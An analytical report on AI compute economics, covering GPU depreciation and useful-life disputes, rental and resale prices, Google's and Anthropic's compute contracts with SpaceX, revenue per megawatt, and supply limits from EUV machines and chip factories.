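Suppose a $30,000 chip earns $12,000 a year after running costs and lasts six years. Its owner can write it off over three years, at $10,000 a year, or over six, at $5,000 a year.

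| Years | Yearly income after running costs | Yearly profit, three-year life | Yearly profit, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 to 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Six-year total | $72,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |

The longer life more than triples profit in the first three years and cuts it in the last three, but the total is the same. If the chip unexpectedly became worthless after three years, a company using the six-year life would still have it on the books at $15,000 and would have to record that amount as a loss. Its three-year profit would then be $6,000, the same as with the shorter life.

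Timing still matters to investors because most chips in a fast-growing fleet are fairly new. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) modelled a fleet of H100s with six-year lives. Depreciation took 40% of the fleet's income after running costs when the fleet wasn't growing, and 29% when it grew 75% a year. Profit margins therefore look about ten points better during a boom, but that gain disappears when growth stops.

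### Book value and market value

A chip's book value is its purchase price minus the depreciation charged so far. After three years of a six-year life, the $30,000 chip has a book value of $15,000. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes book value from what the chip will earn for its owner, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing capability would cost new. The example chip will earn another $36,000. If hardware costs have fallen 33% a year, new chips with the same capability would cost about $9,000. The second-hand price could be above or below that, depending on how long a buyer would have to wait for new chips.

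Under US accounting rules, a company has to write equipment down only if the future cash it expects from the equipment, without any discount for interest, is less than the book value. A chip with a book value of $15,000 and expected future cash of $36,000 would therefore stay at $15,000 even if used chips sold for $5,000. Companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, so the income from newer equipment can make up for weak income from older equipment.

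### Burry's claim and the companies' choices

Michael Burry, made famous by *The Big Short*, pointed out that Nvidia replaces its products every two to three years, while its customers had been assuming longer and longer useful lives for them. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to Fortune (2025), he expected this to inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* reports larger estimates from Burry, averaging a 24% overstatement, and adds that profits would vanish if the companies used a 2.5-year life. The claim about vanishing profits doesn't follow from those estimates, because correcting a 24% overstatement would reduce profits by about a fifth.

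The companies did lengthen their estimates. DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025) gives the changes, drawing on The Economist:

| Company | Useful life of servers |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From four to six years in 2022 |
| Alphabet | From four to six years in 2023 |
| Oracle | From five to six years in 2024 |
| Amazon | From five to six years in 2024, then back to five for some equipment in 2025 |
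| Meta | From five to five and a half years in 2025 |

Hudson Labs found that Microsoft's filings since then give a range of two to six years. CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

In January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its servers and network equipment, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributes the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's 2025 depreciation and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion. Meta expected its change to save about $2.9 billion in depreciation, and its annual report later put the gain in net income at $2.59 billion, Hudson Labs reports. Both companies' estimates cover ordinary servers and network equipment as well as GPUs, so they don't show how long either company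 expects an AI chip to last.

Slightly extending a chip's assumed life can lower yearly depreciation a lot, because the change affects only future charges. Suppose a company has written off two years of a five-year life on a $30,000 chip, which leaves $18,000. If it extends the life to five and a half years, which is 10% longer, the yearly charge drops 14%, from $6,000 to about $5,140.

In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) doubts that any of this is misreporting. Useful life is how long a particular company plans to use its equipment, so two companies can correctly give different estimates for the same chip. A company that plans to sell a chip early should also subtract the expected sale price from the purchase price before calculating depreciation. If it expects to sell the $30,000 chip for $12,000 after three years, it records $6,000 a year in depreciation, only $1,000 more than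 a company that keeps the chip for six years.

Cooper adds that companies eventually have to correct bad estimates. When Amazon shortened its useful-life estimates, it also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early. But such a charge can come years after the profits it corrects, and Burry objected to this delay.

Burry's case is weakest where he infers chips' useful lives from product cycles. A new chip makes an old one worthless only if customers can get enough of the new one. Jensen Huang's remarks about the value of Nvidia's chips changed with what the company needed to sell or defend. In March 2025 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joked that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away." By September 2026, 정 reports, he was describing Nvidia's hardware as a durable, productive asset in high demand among renters.

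### Chips rarely wear out

Some critics argue that heavy use destroys AI chips within one to three years. Zeoli traces this claim to a 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Another common figure, a failure rate of 9% a year, is based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. But most memory errors need only a restart.

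Replacements are much rarer. At the US supercomputing centre NCSA, operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. That is 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, though the H100 rate is based on only those two cards.

Cloud companies have also kept some GPUs for a long time. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s at seven and a half to eight years. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that new technology reduces a GPU's value more than hardware failure does. So a GPU's useful life depends mainly on rents and running costs.

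### Princeton CITP's three tests

When critics questioned the long useful lives, Nvidia replied that old chips can be sold to new buyers. A chip might train leading models for its first years, then run finished models, and end up doing cheaper scientific work. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 paper by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton CITP's technology policy clinic, set out three conditions that would have to hold for this reuse to justify a life of five or six years.

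Reselling older chips would require enough buyers. Kshirsagar noted that Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than the market for used chips could absorb. Most businesses rent their computing. A buyer would also need a building with power and cooling, and the companies that have such buildings are mostly the ones that would be selling.

New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for buyers to absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compared GPUs with Tesla cars, whose second-hand prices fell 25% to 30% a year after Tesla cut the price of new ones. Each Nvidia generation works like a price cut, because it offers more performance per dollar.

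Finally, rents would have to be high enough to show healthy demand for old chips. On 17 December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, according to Silicon Data. Kshirsagar concluded that rents had fallen to little more than running costs.

The last claim looks wrong. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, with $0.05 for electricity and $0.36 for data centre space. An H100 costs about $0.65 an hour to run, by the estimate used earlier to calculate the rent an owner needs. Both chips were therefore renting for at least three times their running costs. H100 rents had fallen close to the full hourly cost of a new chip, which makes buying one less attractive but gives owners no reason to switch theirs off.

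The shortage of second-hand buyers also matters less than it seems, because owners seldom need to sell. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that a GPU server usually stays where it is when a contract ends, and the owner rents it to someone else or to the same customer at a new price. Loan agreements at CoreWeave and two other neoclouds restrict the sale of GPU servers. Rents are therefore a better test of the chips' value than sales. An owner would accept a rent as low as the cost of keeping the machine on, and a customer would pay as much as it would cost to produce the computing in-house.

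### When to switch off an old chip

If a data centre has power to spare, the owner should keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds the costs that switching it off would save. Suppose an A100 rents for $1.30 an hour, the middle of the range that Zeoli gives for September 2026, and costs $0.40 to run. The number of years until the rent no longer covers the running cost is

ln(1.30 ÷ 0.40) ÷ −ln(1 − *f*)

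where *f* is the yearly fall in rent. At 18% a year, Zeoli's estimate of the A100's past decline, the chip would be worth running for about six more years. At 33% a year, it would be worth running for three, until it was about nine years old. If the owner has already committed to paying for the space, only the electricity counts, and the chip should run for longer still.

Kshirsagar's strongest argument concerns data centres that have no power to spare. There, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use to earn more. But a new chip also costs money to buy. Let *r* be each chip's hourly rent, *k* its power use, and *m* the hourly cost of buying the new chip. If other running costs per kilowatt are the same, the owner should keep the old chip as long as

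*r*(old) > [*k*(old) ÷ *k*(new)] × [*r*(new) − *m*]

Take round figures of 1.33 kilowatts for an H100 and 2 kilowatts for a B200, including cooling. Four kilowatts can then run three H100s or two B200s. At Nebius' on-demand prices from October 2026, the three H100s bring in $13.50 an hour and the two B200s $17.00, or 26% more. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team that built a cluster out of used chips, put the price of an eight-GPU B200 system at $600,000, or $75,000 for each GPU. Paid off evenly over five years at 10% interest, that is $2.26 an hour. The break-even rent for the H100 is then

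(2 ÷ 3) × ($8.50 − $2.26) = $4.16

Nebius was charging $4.50, so it would have done slightly better to keep its H100s, assuming it had customers for all of them. This holds even though the calculation favours replacement by assuming that the B200 will rent for $8.50 for five years.

Lower rents don't necessarily make replacement more attractive. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour for an H100, and with the same ratio between the two chips' rents, a B200 would rent for about $3.20, and the H100's break-even rent would be only about $0.65. Kshirsagar's conclusion that H100s would become "untenable at any rental price" requires new chips that earn far more per kilowatt. A future chip could do this. If it used 2 kilowatts, rented for $15 an hour and cost $4 an hour to buy, the break-even rent would be $7.33, and replacing an H100 that rents for $4.50 would clearly pay.

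A megawatt of old chips can earn as much as a megawatt rented out on a long contract, though the long contract offers more security. A megawatt powers about 750 H100s, which earn $18 million a year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts annual revenue per megawatt at about $40 million for CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts at other neoclouds.

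Some owners can't replace their old chips because newer systems need more power and cooling per rack than many older buildings can supply. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites old infrastructure and limited power as reasons that old GPUs remain profitable.

### Renewals and rents in 2026

In autumn 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts were still criticising any cloud company that wrote off its GPUs over six years. Within months, customers were renewing H100 contracts at their original prices. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, when that model will be nine years old. In an interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, Lambda's Stephen Balaban said that some GPUs in his company's fleet were still usable after being written off completely.

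In October 2026, the venture capital firm a16z calculated that rents on Ornn were 9% to 143% above a straight line falling to zero over six years. SemiAnalysis' contract survey gives a similar result for the H100, but only recently. A six-year line starting at $3.05 an hour in early 2023 would have fallen to about $1.53 by April 2026, when the survey's midpoint was $2.40, or 57% higher. In October 2025, the midpoint was $1.70, 4% below the line's $1.78. The survey was therefore evidence against a six-year life until six months of shortage pushed rents above the line.

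Comparing rents with straight-line depreciation is also too generous to the owners, because a chip's value depends on all its future rent. Suppose a chip's yearly income after running costs falls evenly from $6,000 in the first year to $1,000 in the sixth, a total of $21,000. After three years it has $6,000 left to earn, or 29% of the total, but its book value is still 50% of the purchase price. The chip would have to earn as much in its last three years as in its first three to justify that book value, ignoring interest.

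Zeoli argues that GPUs earn more in their early years. In his example, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earns $32,500 after running costs in its first year and about $12,000 in each of its last three. The total is about $101,000, half of it from the first two years. To match this pattern, Zeoli favours recording depreciation of $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth.

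The first-year figure is probably too high for most owners because Zeoli uses SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives extra weight to expensive hyperscalers. At the one-year contract price of late 2023, about $2.98 an hour, the same H100 would have earned about $15,800 in a year. Its income would have been spread more evenly over time, but the chip would have taken longer to pay for itself.

### Second-hand prices

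Used chips sell for very different shares of their original price. These figures from Cao and colleagues are for March 2026. The H100's original price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2023.

| Chip | Original price | Used price | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB), from 2018 | $10,000 | $60 | 99.4% |
| A100 (40 GB), from 2020 | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84% |
| H100 | $30,000 | $18,500 | 38% |

H100s have held their value better than the pessimists expected. In October 2025, DSHR's Blog guessed that a bank repossessing one-year-old GPUs might get 20% of what they had cost. Used three-year-old H100s sold for more than $15,000, which would have been their book value on a six-year depreciation schedule. Used A100s also sold for more than their book value, which by then would have been almost zero.

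But $18,500 is low compared with the rents of the time. At the March contract price of $2.35 an hour, less $0.65 for running costs, an H100 that was always in use would earn back its used price in about 15 months. Buyers may have expected rents to fall. They also had to pay for servers and somewhere to put them, which the price of the bare chip doesn't include.

The shortage raised neither the V100's rent nor its resale price. Cao and colleagues paid $215 per card in May 2024 and $170 in July, and by March 2026 the price had fallen to $60.

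Cao and colleagues also fitted curves to V100 and A100 prices, and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The curves are less reliable than the prices themselves. The V100 curve implies a price of about $700 in May 2024, more than three times what the team paid, perhaps because the curve relies on eBay listings while the team bought in bulk.

### What old GPUs can still do

The team connected 128 of its cheap V100s using only second-hand parts and ran them for a year to test whether eight-year-old chips could serve modern language models. Rebuilding the cluster in March 2026 would have cost about $22,000.

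A V100 has too little memory to hold a large model, so Cao and colleagues split the model into its layers, the successive steps of its calculation, and put as little as one layer on each GPU. Each GPU ran its part and passed the result to the next. The team also rewrote the software so that GPUs could receive new data while still calculating, which cut the time they spent waiting.

On one test with a small Llama model, the 128 V100s processed 224,000 tokens a second, compared with 63,000 for a single B200. On a model about nine times as large, they processed only 1,500 a second, compared with 37,000 for eight B200s. The old hardware was fairly reliable: the team recorded 58 faults in the year, fixed 50 of them with resets, and had to remove only one GPU.

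The V100s' main drawback is their electricity use. On the larger model, they used about 41 times as much energy per token as the B200s. Their electricity cost $0.07 per million tokens at Chinese prices, far below the $0.88 that the AI company Together AI charged for a similar model. An owner with spare power could therefore make money from V100s, but an owner with limited power would produce about 41 times as many tokens by running B200s instead.

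The cost comparison somewhat favors the V100s, because Cao and colleagues count the full price of the B200 system but only the price of the V100 cards, which make up about a third of the used cluster's cost. Few companies would want to write their own software and repair old servers to save on hardware.

### Whether old chips will keep their value

Most of the evidence that GPUs have long useful lives comes from companies that benefit from that conclusion. Nvidia sells GPUs, CoreWeave and Lambda rent them out, and a16z invests in AI companies. Ornn offers financial products that protect owners against falling GPU values. The critics aren't neutral either, since Burry is known for betting on falling share prices.

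The contracts that make the news are also a biased sample, because they leave out chips that have been scrapped. If a provider scraps 600 of its 1,000 A100s and rents out the other 400 until 2029, a survey of contracts would include only the 400. The date a cloud company retires its last P100 is similarly misleading, because it reflects only the chips kept longest. Cao and colleagues estimate that GPUs typically spend about three years in a large data centre, roughly the length of the warranty, after which many are sold second-hand.

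A greater problem is that nearly all the favourable evidence dates from a shortage. MBI Deep Dives points out that rents for old GPUs would probably have been much lower in 2026 without AI coding tools such as Claude Code, and that neither buyers nor sellers can know whether equally valuable uses will keep appearing. For a chip that enters service in 2026, a six-year life depends on rents up to 2032, and the shortage may end well before then.

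CoreWeave will provide a larger test of how well older chips hold their value, because its contracts for more than 130,000 GPUs end in 2027 and those for about 170,000 more end in 2028. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) claims more than the company did. Chief executive Mike Intrator said that customers were competing for the GPUs, but they may not have signed new contracts or agreed on a price.

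## Large contracts and what AI companies earn from compute

Cloud companies sell most compute in private contracts lasting several years, and often agree on the price before they have built the data centre. Dylan Patel estimated in early 2026 that more than 98% of CoreWeave's compute was under contracts of over three years. The prices at which it renews its 2027 contracts may never become public. Rental indices mostly track posted prices, short rentals and one-year contracts, so they miss these deals. The best public evidence on large contracts comes from documents that SpaceX and Anthropic filed in 2026 as they prepared to go public.

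### Why the average price lags

Suppose a provider rents out 1,000 GPUs at $2.00 an hour on four-year contracts, and a quarter of the contracts end each year. The market price then rises to $3.00 and stays there. After a year, 250 GPUs have moved to the new price and the average rent is $2.25. The average takes four years to reach $3.00. If the provider also adds 1,000 GPUs at $3.00 in the first year, the average reaches $2.63 by the end of that year, so the average catches up faster when the fleet is growing. The average also lags when market prices fall, because customers keep paying the old price until their contracts end.

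An AI company that committed early can therefore have much lower costs than a rival that rents the same chips today. When old contracts run out during a shortage, the chips' owner gains. According to Dylan Patel, the AI companies that agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s signed contracts for two or three years. He puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, so the owner's gross margin is 42% at $2.40, compared with 30% at the 2024 price of $2.00. One-year contracts cost $2.00 to $2.70 an hour in March 2026, so these customers got little or no discount for committing longer.

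Tunguz reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% that spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Together, these changes made the smallest contract a new customer could sign 3.6 times as expensive. The effect on CoreWeave's average price depends on how much capacity it sells at the new rate. If that is 2% of the fleet, the average rises 0.4%. If CoreWeave doubles its fleet and sells all the new capacity at the higher price, the average rises 10%.

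### What Google and Anthropic pay SpaceX

SpaceX, which trains its own AI models, had spare capacity in its Colossus data centres in 2026. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs there from October 2026 to June 2029. News reports and Dwarkesh Patel gave the price as $900 million a month, or $11.21 per GPU-hour, but SpaceX's filing put it at $920 million, The Next Web reported. With 730 hours in an average month, that is

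$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = $11.46 per GPU-hour

Dwarkesh Patel wrote in July that the GPUs were a mix of GB200s and GB300s, and that Google was paying roughly twice the spot price. The premium has shrunk since then because spot prices have risen. On Ornn, a B200 cost $6.75 an hour in September and $8.92 in early December, so Google's premium over the index fell from 70% to 28%. Some of the remaining premium pays for better equipment, because GB200s and GB300s come in large linked systems and the contract also includes ordinary processors and memory.

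Google is also paying for flexibility. After 31 December 2026, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Dallas Express. Only the first six months at the full rate are therefore firm, worth about $5.5 billion of a possible $30 billion. Google described the deal as bridge capacity to meet a surge in demand. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Elon Musk said in late November that Google wanted more, though Musk has an obvious interest in saying so.

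Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has changed since the companies announced it in May. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings. The prices per GPU-hour in this table are calculated from those terms.

| Contract | Monthly price | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.46 | End of March 2027 |
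| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | $5.27 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | $3.1 billion | Not stated | – | April and May 2027 |

Under the June terms, Anthropic paid less than half as much per GPU as Google, probably because many of its GPUs were older. In May, Anthropic announced more than 300 megawatts for more than 220,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, close to what an H100 needs and well below the 2.1 kilowatts a GB300 needs. If most of the GPUs were H100s, $5.27 was about twice the price of a one-year H100 contract.

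The October terms could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but most of that isn't firm either. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December. Anthropic can give notice on one agreement from January and on the other from March, so its firm payments from December onwards total $12 billion to $19 billion.

Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A seller gains from short contracts if it expects prices to rise or may want the chips back. SpaceX also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers. These deals are therefore better evidence of the price of compute for a few months during a shortage than of the price for three years. At about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, Google pays $48 million a year per megawatt. That is much closer to what CoreWeave gets for contracts of three to six months than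 to what other neoclouds get for five-year contracts.

### What a megawatt costs and earns

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, Dylan Patel says that capacity usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. The next table converts his figures to GPU-hours, assuming that a megawatt powers 480 GB300s.

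| | Million dollars per megawatt a year | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cost of capacity | 10–15 | 2.40–3.60 |
| Most deals at the end of 2027 (his forecast) | Under 20 | Under 4.80 |
| SpaceX's sales to Anthropic and Google (his figures) | 25–40 | 5.90–9.50 |
| Google's contract (calculated from the filing) | 48 | 11.46 |
| Anthropic's revenue | Up to 50 | Up to 11.90 |

The two figures for Google's contract probably differ because they assume different amounts of power per GPU.

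Anthropic's accounts make the $50 million plausible, but only for compute that serves customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so it earned $2.07 for each dollar it spent on compute. If a megawatt cost $10 million to $15 million, Anthropic earned $21 million to $31 million per megawatt across all its compute. Dylan Patel estimates that AI companies use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. If that holds for Anthropic, each megawatt that served customers earned $52 million to $78 million.

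The gap between cost and revenue lets the leading AI companies outbid others. Suppose a company that runs open-weight models can earn $18 million a year from a megawatt. It can't pay more than that without losing money, whereas Anthropic could pay $25 million and still keep half its revenue from the megawatt. Dylan Patel says that running open-weight models already earns more than the usual price of $10 million to $15 million, and that this has started to push prices up. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. He thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% in 2028.

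But Anthropic couldn't yet pay such prices for all its compute. Compute cost 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, and at twice the price it would have cost 97%, leaving almost nothing for salaries and other expenses. An AI company can pay a very high price for a few extra megawatts because it pays much less for the rest. Research compute brings in no revenue right away, so how much a company will pay for it depends on how much it expects future models to earn.

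Expensive short-term compute reduced Anthropic's profits in the third quarter. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which its filing says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, partly because of $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The filing doesn't specify how much more the short-term compute cost. If it cost twice as much as multi-year compute, Anthropic paid $2.5 billion extra, and that margin would otherwise have been about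 30%.

### Why most compute may sell for much less

Dylan Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, when he thinks the leading AI companies could earn $70 million to $80 million from each one. He attributes the lower price to the way cloud companies finance data centres. Most can't afford to build before they have a customer, so they first sign a contract for several years and then borrow against it to pay for construction. When they negotiate the price, they have no finished machines to offer and can't build without the customer's signature, so they settle for a price that covers their costs and a decent margin.

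SpaceX and Meta are in a stronger position because they can pay for data centres themselves. Once the machines are running, they can use them or rent them to whichever AI company needs them most. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), puts the capital cost of GB300 systems at about $37 million per megawatt. A year's rent at $40 million per megawatt would cover that, before running costs. But a company that builds without a customer risks the shortage ending before the machines are ready.

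In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel found it odd that Anthropic could earn at least four times what compute sells for. He would expect AI companies to bid up the price until it nearly matched their revenue. Dylan Patel explained why that may take longer than a year. But the gap could also shrink without rents rising to $50 million per megawatt. Such a large gap gives other companies a reason to build without a customer, and lenders a reason to finance them. If they do, the extra supply could close part of the gap. Competition between AI companies, or rules that stop them from releasing their best models, could close more of it by lowering what they earn.

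Anthropic's plans suggest that buyers who can wait still get much better prices. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is leasing equipment for data centres that outside partners will run, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic expects this capacity to replace its short-term compute at a lower cost. Short-term prices could therefore stay high for many months and still be a poor guide to what the same companies will pay in 2028.

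### Who gets the difference

Dylan Patel thinks users get most of the value AI produces. He believes Meta and the trading firm Jane Street earn far more by using Anthropic's models than Anthropic earns by selling them. SemiAnalysis itself was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, and Nishball and colleagues say the results justified the spending. These customers are unusually keen, so we can't tell from them how much a typical business gains.

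Profits from AI have shifted from hardware and power suppliers toward AI companies. Nishball and colleagues write that suppliers of chips, power and memory made nearly all the money from 2023 to 2025, while AI companies earned very little on each token. By May 2026, Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen within months from 38% to over 70%. Much of the increase came from producing tokens more cheaply. In one test, better software raised a B300's output on the same model from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's margin rose even on its Opus models, whose price it had cut by two-thirds.

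Cloud companies gained where their contracts came up for renewal. Memory makers gained more, as memory prices rose sixfold in a year. Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had barely raised their prices. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Vera Rubin systems would cost $38.1 million per megawatt, only 2% more than GB300 systems, while delivering more than twice the performance per watt. Buyers would therefore get most of the improvement. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could charge much more, perhaps by raising the price of the memory modules it sells separately from the GPU, which would carry less risk of trouble with competition regulators.

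Suppose an AI company earns $50 million from a megawatt. Renting that capacity for $13 million leaves it $37 million, but renting it from SpaceX for $40 million leaves it $10 million, and the $27 million difference goes to SpaceX. Nvidia may then notice SpaceX's profit and raise its chip prices, and memory makers may notice Nvidia's profit and raise theirs. Dylan Patel expects price increases to spread through the industry this way, but at different speeds. SpaceX and the memory makers raised prices quickly, while TSMC has moved slowly.

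Dylan Patel calls this "super inflationary". During a shortage, however, a higher chip price doesn't by itself raise rents, because customers are already bidding against each other for a fixed number of GPUs. It mainly moves profit from cloud companies to Nvidia and its suppliers. In the longer term, though, a higher chip price makes old capacity more expensive to replace, so rents have less room to fall once supply catches up. They could still fall further if competition later forced Nvidia to accept lower margins.

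### Whose money pays for the demand

High rents are less likely to last if AI companies pay them with investors' money instead of revenue. In the first half of 2025, investors' money largely did pay for them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in that period. A year later, these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue. Tully reported that Anthropic also took in $3.45 billion more cash in the first half of 2026 than it spent on operations and equipment. Its reported net loss of about $80 billion came mostly from a change in the recorded value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

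Anthropic's customers were therefore paying enough to cover its compute bill by 2026. There is less evidence that OpenAI's customers were. In August, Dylan Patel said only that people believed the company could start making a profit in the third quarter.

Future bills are much larger. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. Anthropic owes at least $276 billion of it to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its own customers have committed to far less, with about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June. Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice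 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Some of the money for these commitments may come from the suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also buy its products. Forlini reports that the chip designer Broadcom could provide $42 billion in financing for Anthropic's new infrastructure, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. An order financed by the supplier is weaker evidence of demand than one the customer pays for out of revenue.

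Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. But Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute will get much more expensive assumes tenfold growth. If revenue grew about fivefold, the price of compute would hardly have to rise.

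It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's customers are making money from AI. The number paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and Rijo reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Businesses rarely increase their spending that much on something they find useless, but they may be hoping for future savings or afraid of falling behind competitors. Dylan Patel, who is optimistic about demand, says companies building applications on AI models have created very little value so far.

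If those customers cut back, AI companies would still have to pay for much of their compute. Their best option would be to sublet what they didn't need, as start-ups did in 2024, but AI companies have far more compute than those start-ups had. Dylan Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic each expected to have over five gigawatts by the end of 2026. A tenth of their combined capacity would be at least one gigawatt, or about 480,000 GB300s, which is more than four times as many GPUs as Google rents from SpaceX.

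## Supply: how fast more compute can be built

High rents lead companies to build more capacity, and the new capacity eventually pushes rents down. After the H100 shortage of 2023, this took about a year, because Nvidia could still get more chips made. How long it takes after 2026 depends on the slowest step between a chip factory and a working data centre.

Chipmakers print processors on silicon wafers, cut the wafers up and package each processor with memory. Server makers build the packages into servers, and cloud companies install the servers in buildings with enough power and cooling.

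| Step | Time to add capacity | Main limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Years, at about 30% more output a year | Mirrors and other specialised parts |
| Processor wafers | Three to five years until a new factory reaches full output | Factory space |
| Memory | About two years to build a factory | Too few new factories since 2023 |
| Packaging | Less than for wafers | Tight but easing |
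| Servers | Months | Memory prices |
| Data centre buildings | Eight months to a year | Skilled workers |
| Power | Depends on the source | Grid connections, turbines and permits |

### Lithography machines and wafers

Factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel calculated how many of them a gigawatt of compute needs. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from N3, the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages

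75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Producing a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about three and a half machines, worth $1.2 billion. A data centre that houses a gigawatt of chips costs about $50 billion, including the chips.

In early 2026, Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines that year, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 in 2030. ASML has since announced faster growth. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 110 machines in 2028, reaching Patel's 2030 figure two years early. Customers had already booked nearly all the capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking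 about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, and it started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

EUV machines probably won't be the tightest limit before 2028. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of them at the start of 2026, and with ASML's planned output they should have about 425 by the end of 2027. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, that is enough to make about 120 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. Dylan Patel expects EUV to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. Until then, chipmakers are short of cleanrooms, the nearly dust-free halls that house the machines.

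TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors. SemiWiki reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". If TSMC started a factory in early 2026 in response to the shortage, the factory would reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

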